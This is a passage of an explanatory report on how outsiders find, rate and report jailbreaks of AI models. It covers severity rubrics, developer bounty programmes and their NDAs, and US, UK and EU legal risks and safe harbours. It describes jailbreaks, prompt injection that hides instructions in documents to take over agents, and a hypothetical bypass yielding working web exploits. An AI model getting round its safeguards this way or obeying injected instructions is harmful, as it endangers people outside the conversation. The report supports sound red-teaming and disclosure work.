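Everything else is a "behavioural flaw", a category that includes flattery, manipulation, hate speech and most other problems with safeguards. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to release one in time and whether secrecy would help the public. For example, consumers choosing a chatbot might benefit from learning immediately that one product handles mental health badly.

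Anthropic and Transluce treat fixability in nearly opposite ways. The lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise a finding's severity on the CJS scale, but under Transluce's tests it can move the finding out of the security category altogether. Both rules make sense, because Anthropic is measuring danger and Transluce is deciding whether advance notice would help. But a finder who used Transluce's categories to measure danger could badly underrate a severe bypass that nobody knows how to fix. Transluce covers this case with a separate exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help attackers.

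### One bypass under all three schemes

In a hypothetical case, a researcher spends several weeks developing a bypass for a hosted model. The bypass gets the model to write working exploits for nine of twelve types of flaw in web software, which would save a skilled attacker days of work. No other public tool or model can do this. The bypass succeeds about one time in five, takes experience to use and fails on longer tasks. The researcher has told only the developer, which thinks a retrained classifier could block it.

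| Fact | CJS | CNAS | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves experts days, and nothing else can do it | Capability gain: high | Unlocks: high | Gives attackers meaningful help |
| Works on nine of twelve types of flaw, all in one domain | Breadth: high | Universality: middle | Serious cyber capability |
| Works one time in five, in experienced hands | Ease of weaponisation: fairly low | No separate axis | Reproducible |
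| Fails on longer tasks | No separate axis | Depth: lowest | Not a test |
| Known only to the finder and the developer | Discoverability: zero | Diffusion: lowest | Not a test |
| A new classifier could block it | No reason to raise the level | Not an axis | Feasible fix |
| **Result** | **Probably medium or high** | **A dangerous capability in few hands** | **Security vulnerability, so tell the developer first** |

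The case is serious under all three schemes, but small changes in the facts would make their ratings differ. If someone posted the bypass online, its CJS score and CNAS diffusion would rise, while its Transluce category would stay the same. If a competitor released a model that wrote the same exploits for anyone, the CJS score would be zero on reassessment, regardless of the other axes. If the bypass also worked on longer tasks, only the CNAS grading would be certain to change.

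If a bypass also worked on a second developer's model, the result under each of the three would not directly change, although more people would then need to act. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, does count this in the 0-to-10 score described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A quarter of the score comes from the share of tested developers that the bypass affects, and another 15% from the share of tested models. A bypass that worked on every tested model would therefore get four points whatever it unlocked. This is useful for deciding whom to warn, but it could overstate the danger of a widespread bypass that produces only rude jokes.

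None of these schemes settles the question NCSC and UK AISI raised about deployment. Resilient Cyber argues that a bypass in a customer service chatbot is very different from the same bypass in an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has long had this problem because it measures severity in the abstract. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS, partly because it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The objection to ignoring deployment is strongest when an attacker hijacks someone else's AI agent. It matters less when the user is the attacker, since someone who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever deployment gives the best answers.

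### Should developers grade themselves?

Applying a rubric still requires judgement, usually the developer's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to underrate a successful bypass. They add that a finding one company treats as top severity might hardly interest another. They write that companies contest the severity ratings given by Gleave's organisation, despite its close contacts at many developers, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Their account gives only one side, but the incentive they describe is real.

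There are also good reasons to involve the developer, which can see whether its monitoring caught the attempt, whether other accounts have used the same method and how the safeguards fit together. Outside graders would need to see the dangerous outputs, which adds another place they could leak from. Resilient Cyber acknowledges that some software vendors score their own flaws, but predicts that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will have trouble winning trust.

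Anthropic's rule against lowering a computed level gives some protection, but it applies only after someone has chosen the four scores. The capability gain score matters most because a zero ends the assessment, and it is also the score a developer has the strongest incentive to set too low. It is one of the easier scores for outsiders to check. A qualified expert doesn't need the developer's logs to see whether existing tools or other public models produce the same result.

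Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and that finders be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could still overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published totals. This would cost less than sending every report to an outside panel, and the developer could start on a fix while the dispute continues. The totals would reveal little about a company that receives only a few serious reports a year, but a developer that overruled the experts on most of its serious reports would be expected to explain why.

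## Where can an outside finder report a bypass today?

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report a serious bypass. Both companies' paid programmes require finders to sign an NDA, and critics think these agreements restrict disclosure far more than is necessary for safety.

### What a survey of 264 vendors found

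Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They drew a sample of 264 companies, after merging duplicates, from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file and searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web and the company's own site. They found 168 policies, which they coded for scope, rewards, legal terms and treatment of AI problems.

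The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. Only 18% of the 264 companies explicitly mentioned AI risks.

The survey's 27% acceptance rate for bypass reports is based on only the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaking. Three of them accepted such reports and eight excluded them, so vendors that explicitly accepted bypass reports made up about 1% of the sample.

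Most of the others had not addressed the subject, though some may still accept a good report. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through its AI agent, although its policy didn't mention AI. Another 49 companies with no AI rules took reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose submission forms include AI categories. A finder can file a bypass there but won't know beforehand whether the company will treat it as valid.

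These averages are a poor guide to frontier developers, because the sample includes many companies that sell data analysis tools or build products on other companies' models. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The survey also ends in August 2025, before several of today's programmes opened.

Policies that mentioned AI were generally more useful to finders. About two thirds gave a timetable for replies, and a similar share offered safe harbour. Of the policies that didn't mention AI, 31% gave a timetable and 18% offered safe harbour.

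Vendors were much more open to reports of threats to their own property. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, accepted reports of it. When vendors excluded an AI problem, the most common reasons were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or was expected behaviour (seven). Five said such problems could not be reproduced reliably, and only two said they could not be patched.

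Another reason Google's policy gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That test is sensible for conventional flaws, where the usual worry is that one user will harm another, and it also works for a bypass that produces a rude joke. It fails for a bypass that produces weapons instructions, because the victims are outside the conversation.

### Anthropic's two programmes

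The table shows the routes for reporting bypasses to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, with the date of the latest terms or description. The details come from the companies' own pages, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compared seven developers.

| Route | What it takes | Entry | Pay | What the finder may disclose |
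|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weapons programme (May 2025, still running in August 2026) | Universal bypasses in high-risk domains such as biological weapons | Application and NDA | Up to $25,000 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic cyber programme (July 2026) | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Anyone, no NDA | None | May publish once the timing is agreed, and may tell other affected developers |
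| Anthropic email, modelbugbounty@anthropic.com (May 2026) | Any bypass or safety problem | Anyone | None offered | No terms specific to bypasses |
| OpenAI biology programme (July 2026) | Universal biology bypasses | Application and NDA | $50,000 | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
| Google's in-product feedback (August 2026) | Individual harmful answers | Any user | None | No terms |
| SpaceXAI email, safety@x.ai (August 2026) | "Model issues" | Anyone | None offered | No terms |

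Anthropic's programme for weapons-related bypasses grew out of an invitation-only bounty, announced in August 2024, for people with experience of jailbreaking language models. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the May 2025 version, in which the company asked participants to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. A weakness found at that stage endangers nobody until the classifiers go live, so the company can fix it before attackers can exploit it.

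The cyber programme came out of the June dispute over Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's plan for it in early July, and Anthropic then opened it on HackerOne. Its terms are close to traditional coordinated disclosure, except that they set no deadline after which the finder may publish regardless. The announcement named only Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so a finder with a bypass of the newer model should check the current scope before relying on these terms.

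Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure made Anthropic more open about cyber bypasses, since the US government had just forced Fable 5 offline. The timing supports them, but there is also a safety reason to treat biology more strictly. A software company can patch a flaw that a model helped someone exploit, whereas instructions for a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades. That would justify tighter control over the model's answers, but it less clearly justifies secrecy about a bypass that no longer works.

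Some bypasses fit neither programme, such as a narrow one that gets a model to help with a chemical weapon. Anthropic's policy for conventional security flaws, last updated on 7 May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but asks people to report them by email with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem.

Under that policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and allows researchers to report similar flaws to other companies. It also supports their right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. Jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope, so it is unclear whether these terms apply to an emailed bypass, or whether the policy's safe harbour does, which matters for a finder's legal exposure. A careful finder could ask Anthropic about both points before sending the details.

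### OpenAI pays more but covers less

OpenAI's biology programme began as a series of short campaigns. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biology test questions. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account.

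The reward depends on defeating a challenge that OpenAI defined in advance. This makes claims easy to judge, but a bypass that produces dangerous help on some other biological question might not qualify. OpenAI may still pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

From late July, the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell participating researchers about later changes. People outside the programme therefore can't tell from the July announcement whether the programme now covers GPT-6.2 Astra. The announcement also gives no time limit for a reply.

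A second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, accepts few bypasses despite its broader name. OpenAI (2026) launched it on 25 March for AI-specific abuse that isn't a conventional security flaw. It mainly covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take over another person's AI agent. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. The programme also covers agents that take harmful actions and ways of evading account bans.

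OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, but it may make an exception for a flaw that offers a direct path to "user harm" and has a specific fix. A finder whose bypass gets a model to plan cyberattacks could try to report it under this exception, though it would be an awkward fit because most of the people harmed would not be users. OpenAI has no bypass programme for cyberattacks comparable to its biology programme.

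OpenAI pays for conventional security flaws on a different scale. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn the finder a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A universal biology bypass therefore earns the finder more than most critical security flaws do, but less than a third of the maximum.

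It is hard to say whether $50,000 is enough. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal bypass of GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,000. That leaves room for a profit, but the estimate has no upper limit, and a participant who fails gets little or nothing. FAR.AI's estimate for Fable 5 was the same, but Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, so it will probably attract people who found a bypass by chance, who want credit or whose employer pays for the work, and few who need the income.

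### The other developers

Google runs a separate bounty for abuse of its products. According to the Future of Life Institute, in July 2025 the bounty covered prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, among other things, but excluded jailbreaks. Google directs people who find bypasses to the feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried.

One Google tool is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". The user gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happened next. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, where users explain why the answer broke the law in their country. Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Both tools deal with a single answer and have no place to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions. This makes them close to useless for reporting a universal bypass, though they may help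 Google count bad answers.

Published safety grades do not show this difference. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The category covers much more than reporting channels, so a finder can't rely on the grade to predict how a company will respond.

Meta's bounty has long focused on privacy and security problems, such as recovering training data from a model, and it still excluded jailbreaks and other content issues in August 2026. SpaceXAI's bounty also excludes them but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper reported a serious bypass to that address in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

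It is less clear whether Microsoft accepts bypass reports. Piao and colleagues counted it among nine vendors that actively supported AI reports, but that group also includes Google and Meta, which both exclude bypasses. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the survey, and it published a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws. One category in the table, for inputs that reliably make a model produce highly unexpected output, might include bypasses. A finder may therefore want to ask Microsoft whether a particular bypass qualifies before counting on a reward or a fix.

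In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed no bounty for universal bypasses at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That entry is more than a year old, and a company without a bounty may still read reports sent by email. A reporting channel would also solve only part of the problem, because the bypass that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 was already public and DeepSeek did not need a private report to learn about it.

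Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some companies' lack of interest. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's own record of a risk could help prove negligence in court. A company that invites no reports creates fewer such records.

Their evidence that this affects reporting policies is circumstantial. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. But OpenAI runs one of the few bypass programmes, so concern about liability evidently doesn't stop a company from having one. Ignoring reports is also risky for the developer, because the finder can use a copy of the email to show that the developer was told.

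### Selling or entering a bypass elsewhere

A finder can also report a bypass through a third party. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, $2,500 for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code, and $15,000 for working out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The bypass reward is low compared with OpenAI's, but 0DIN buys bypasses that would not qualify as universal. Before submitting one, the finder should check which developers will receive it and whether it can still be published.

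Contests suit people who want to look for bypasses more than people who already have one, because the organiser chooses the models and the forbidden tasks, and a bypass found during ordinary use may not match any of them. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for bypass methods that work on leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Finders can also use FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026 that sends reports into CERT/CC's coordination process.

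### Is permanent silence necessary?

Companies have good reason to want some secrecy. If a participant publishes a working biology bypass before the developer has fixed it, someone could use it to get help with a weapon. A contract gives the developer more assurance than a stranger's informal promise. It can also keep test questions confidential, which OpenAI needs in order to reuse the challenge.

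Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but they object to how much the NDAs cover and how long they last. The terms they quote from Anthropic's weapons programme forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under NDA. Because this includes communications, a participant could not tell anyone if OpenAI rejected a valid report or took six months to act on it.

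Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped establish coordinated disclosure, asked why a researcher would accept such terms, possibly without pay, "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast the NDAs with older software practice, in which finders usually kept a flaw private for a few months and could still warn other affected companies. Legal scholars have also documented NDAs spreading through ordinary bug bounties, so AI companies did not invent the practice.

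The strength of the companies' case for secrecy depends on what the finder wants to reveal. Weapon instructions stay dangerous even after a developer fixes the bypass. The exact text of a bypass may too, because a small variation might still work or the same text might work on another model. A developer could reasonably want both kept secret indefinitely.

Permanent secrecy is much harder to defend when it covers a bypass's existence, which model it affected, when the finder reported it and when the developer fixed it. Attackers can do little with this information, while governments and business customers can use it to judge whether a company responds promptly. OpenAI disclosed comparable facts about the bypasses UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, so a bounty participant could safely publish similar ones after a fix.

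The NDAs may also stop a finder from warning a second developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unclear whether either company's programme lets participants do this when a bypass works on several models. There is almost no safety reason to forbid it if the finder uses a secure channel, because the second developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. Anthropic allows it in the cyber programme, which suggests that a company can accept its competitors receiving the same report.

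Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed terms are fairly modest. Participants would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also inform government bodies and other affected developers. This would meet the companies' main safety concern and most of the critics' objections. It would be hard to decide how general a description has to be, because a skilled reader may be able to rebuild an unusual technique just from knowing its type.

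Until the terms change, finders have the most bargaining power before they sign. Someone who already has a bypass and wants to warn another developer should get written permission before signing, or consider a reporting route without an NDA.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Organisations that test models by agreement with a developer negotiate their own terms, which can leave more room for publication. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the dates of one such arrangement. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December.

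SecureBio tested versions of the same model with different safeguards switched on. An early version with the biology classifiers disabled rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone using the public product probably wouldn't have found the weakness.

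The public therefore learned only after release which layer had been weak and that OpenAI had responded. SecureBio's report did not need a working attack to be informative. A participant in OpenAI's biology bounty who found something comparable would need the company's consent to publish even that level of detail.

Some evaluators now have even closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

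OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the evaluators METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. How much it redacts will depend on how broadly it interprets "confidential", which could cover a working bypass or a success rate that is merely embarrassing.

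These assessors may see far more sensitive material than bounty participants do, yet they have stronger rights to publish. That weakens the argument that only a complete ban on disclosure can keep dangerous details safe. But reviewing reports line by line takes staff time, and a company can do this more easily for four organisations than for hundreds of individual finders. For bounties, it could instead use a standard clause that lets any participant name the model, the type of harm and the relevant dates once the fix is in place.

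## What legal risks does a finder run?

Finders who don't join a bounty programme, and so don't sign an NDA, have still accepted the developer's terms of use by opening an account. Testing a safeguard usually breaks those terms. The most likely penalty is losing the account, but computer misuse law, copyright law and laws against possessing certain material may also apply.

### Account bans

Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited jailbreaking its models without permission, and OpenAI's terms have prohibited bypassing its safety measures. Other common clauses can unintentionally restrict researchers. Longpre and Appel point to bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which a company could apply to anyone who uses a script to send a model thousands of test questions.

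The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how account bans affected two research projects. One team tested jailbreaks on chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reported trouble. The team left Baidu's Ernie out of the main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. In the other project, Midjourney banned a researcher named Southen twice after he reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

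A developer can also restrict an account without closing it. For example, OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra's refusals stricter for flagged users. A flagged tester might then wrongly conclude that OpenAI had fixed a bypass that still works for other users.

### Computer misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or, in some circumstances, to exceed authorised access. Security researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms of use could violate the Act. On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute most cases based only on breaking contractual limits, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

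The U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings mainly to make the type of product or service tested, or its users, safer.

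That definition fits some AI testing badly. A bypass that gets a model to write exploits is fairly similar to a security flaw, but one that produces instructions for a biological weapon mainly endangers people who don't use the service. Tests for bias or false information fit the definition even less well. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026). HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but had received no further guidance as of January 2026.

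The first part of the policy probably offers more protection than the second to someone typing prompts into their own account, who has broken a contract but has not stolen a password or broken into a server. The good-faith rule matters more if the testing goes beyond the model, for example into the developer's internal systems.

JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the Justice Department's policy does not affect civil liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so a developer can still sue a finder. The developer might struggle to win a CFAA case over prompts alone, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. But it could also sue for breach of contract, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive for an individual to defend against.

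### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for testing whether AI systems produce harmful or otherwise undesirable output.

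The Librarian of Congress refused to grant this research an exemption to section 1201. According to the Federal Register (2024), the Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

The U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning favored finders. The office concluded that filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not control access in the sense the law requires. A password does because users must supply it to get in, whereas a chatbot's safeguards let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts without any such step. The office added that the model appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the user has not disabled or removed anything. It also thought that opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban was not circumvention.

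The office even worried that an exemption could do harm, by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, mostly agreed but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would be circumvention. It also gave weight to academics who said section 1201 discouraged their work. The Copyright Office found their statements too vague because they included no specific example of research that anyone had abandoned over the law.

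The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that researchers threatened with a section 1201 claim over these techniques may have grounds to call the threat bogus. A court could still disagree with the Copyright Office, and breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The office also considered only models offered as online services, so its reasoning applies less directly to testing a downloaded model.

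The next round has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with supporters' evidence due by 7 December 2026. Researchers who want a different result on AI would need to provide the concrete examples that were missing in 2024.

### Britain's narrow reform

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to programs or data on a computer. The Act has no general defence for good-faith research. A chatbot's customers are authorised to use it, but it is less clear whether they remain authorised when they deliberately break its rules.

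Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published in May 2026, cites people briefed on the proposal who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, a group of about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would also have to do the testing themselves and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability.

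These conditions would make the defence almost useless for testing safeguards. Sending prompts to a chatbot is not scanning, and a tester who had to stop at the first forbidden answer could not find out whether a bypass was universal or how often it worked. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final law may be broader.

### What EU law and the code of practice protect

EU countries have their own computer crime laws, within limits set by a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. The directive requires them to criminalise intentionally accessing a system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. This should help a finder who uses an ordinary account, though a prosecutor could argue that a safeguard is a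 security measure.

Legal protections vary by country. In December 2025, Portugal exempted some good-faith security research from punishment, on conditions that include promptly reporting any findings. Like the American policy, this exemption was written with conventional vulnerabilities in mind.

Under the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety and security chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase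 the risk.

The ban on technical retaliation is especially valuable because it should cover account bans. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators who are given access by the developer, so a stranger who finds a bypass probably can't rely on it. The code is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and SpaceXAI signed the safety and security chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

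### When the output itself is illegal

Finders usually save a model's answers as evidence, and some answers are illegal to keep. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research and journalism can count as an excuse, but a hobbyist might find it harder to persuade a court. American law focuses more on what people do with such information. For example, it is a federal crime to distribute bomb-making instructions intending that someone use them in a violent crime.

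Sexual images of children carry the clearest legal risk, because possessing them is a serious crime in both countries and a researcher cannot count on good intentions as a defence. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce such images, which suggests that anyone else who runs these tests is legally exposed. Nobody should try to generate this material to prove that a safeguard has failed. For weapons-related bypasses, a finder can reduce the risk by using the least dangerous question that demonstrates the problem and asking the developer how to handle the output before sending or storing more of it.

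### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban someone who tests in good faith within stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour to protect AI researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to US policymakers, arguing that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws.

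In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that every major developer still lacked comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

That year, a paper by 34 specialists in AI, security, law and other fields, which Longpre and Appel summarise, proposed a more detailed arrangement. Each developer would publish rules of engagement, which tell testers what they may and may not do, and promise not to take legal action without evidence that someone had broken them. Researchers would therefore not have to prove good intentions. The paper also supplies legal wording for developers to adopt, and recommends covering safety failures as well as conventional security flaws.

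On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that companies can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support a researcher if a third party sues over authorised work. The terms apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a finder who tries one bypass on three developers' models needs each developer to grant protection.

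HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance explicitly includes "safety bypasses". Under it, a company can't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone that someone acted in bad faith. HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies by default in new programmes, but each company must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not expand the list of products a programme covers.

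### Which developers protect bypass testing?

HackerOne's launch announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that had adopted the AI terms. Programmes that adopt them display a badge, so a finder can check a developer's HackerOne page for it before testing.

A developer can also give permission by inviting people to test, and a finder who stays within that invitation has a good defence against a claim of unauthorised access. The table shows what the main promises cover.

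| Source of protection | Does it cover bypass testing? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for conventional security flaws | Unclear, because the policy excludes jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Yes, for cyber bypasses of the models in scope |
| Anthropic's weapons programme and OpenAI's biology programme | Yes, for accepted applicants and the specified types of bypass |
| Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's bounties | No, because they exclude bypasses |
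| HackerOne's AI terms | Yes, if the developer has adopted them and the model is in scope |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for evaluators with access from a developer that has signed |

Someone who accidentally finds a narrow chemical weapons bypass may have no clear protection from any developer, even though several would presumably want to know about it.

### Would a safe harbour shelter misuse?

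Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and their requests might look exactly like a researcher's. The Record reports that the UK government similarly worries about giving malicious hackers legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals.

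Legal protection could depend on a finder's conduct rather than on a claim to be a researcher. HackerOne's definition of good faith excludes extortion and requires testers to try to avoid harm. Rules of engagement could also require them to report serious findings quickly and keep dangerous output private. A person who collected weapons instructions for months and told nobody would then have little claim to protection.

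Another approach is to vet researchers in advance. The 2024 proposal suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could do this, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Vetting gives developers more assurance, but it can exclude the independent finders who most need protection. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy adviser, made this objection to Britain's accreditation plan, saying it would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

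The risk of misuse is a much stronger argument against a technical safe harbour than against a legal one. A promise not to sue leaves the developer's safeguards running and does not bind the police, so it gives a would-be attacker very little. Promising never to ban testers, however, could disable account monitoring, which is itself a safeguard. A developer could instead suspend suspicious accounts as usual, then restore them and refund any lost fees if the owner shows that the work followed the rules. The 2024 proposal included an independent review of appeals for this reason.

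### Silence and anonymity

Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. Their number is hard to estimate because people who stay silent rarely leave a record. The Copyright Office found no examples, but this is weak evidence that the problem is small, because it was looking only for research deterred by section 1201. The Ernie case suggests that bans can push researchers towards more tolerant companies, whose models then get more scrutiny.

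Finders are probably most likely to stay silent when they have the most to lose and no institution behind them, like a freelance programmer whose work depends on their account. Evaluators with a contract have much less to fear. The Record reports that some British firms route sensitive security research through countries with clearer laws, an option few individuals have.

Other finders may hide their names, as rain forest puppy did in the early days of software disclosure. Anonymity works less well against the developer of a hosted model. If a report includes the exact text of a bypass, the developer can search its logs for the account that used it. An anonymous finder also can't easily claim a reward.

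Longpre and Appel recommend a channel that lets people report anonymously and keep talking to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Developers would also need to promise not to use their logs to identify the person reporting. Without that promise, a nervous finder may prefer to post the bypass from a throwaway account, where attackers can read it as soon as the developer does.

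## What has gone wrong in past disclosures?

Fear of legal trouble keeps some finders quiet, but the two best-known lawsuits over disclosure gave the flaws far more publicity than a conference talk would have. Most other failures involved no lawyers and happened because the flaw became public early or the company never properly answered the finder.

### Lawsuits that backfired

In 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems, showed that an attacker could run their own code on a Cisco router. Many people in the industry had believed this was impossible in practice. Cisco learned of the work before the public did. In April it released a fix for the flaw Lynn had used, but it did not make clear to customers how serious the flaw was.

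Lynn planned to describe the attack at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 27 July. Days beforehand, Cisco and ISS decided to withdraw the talk, and Cisco sent people to cut Lynn's pages out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway, leaving out details that listeners would have needed to copy the attack. The two companies took Lynn and the organisers to court that day. On 28 July Lynn agreed to an order not to discuss the subject again. Cisco published an advisory on 29 July, when copies of the slides were already spreading online.

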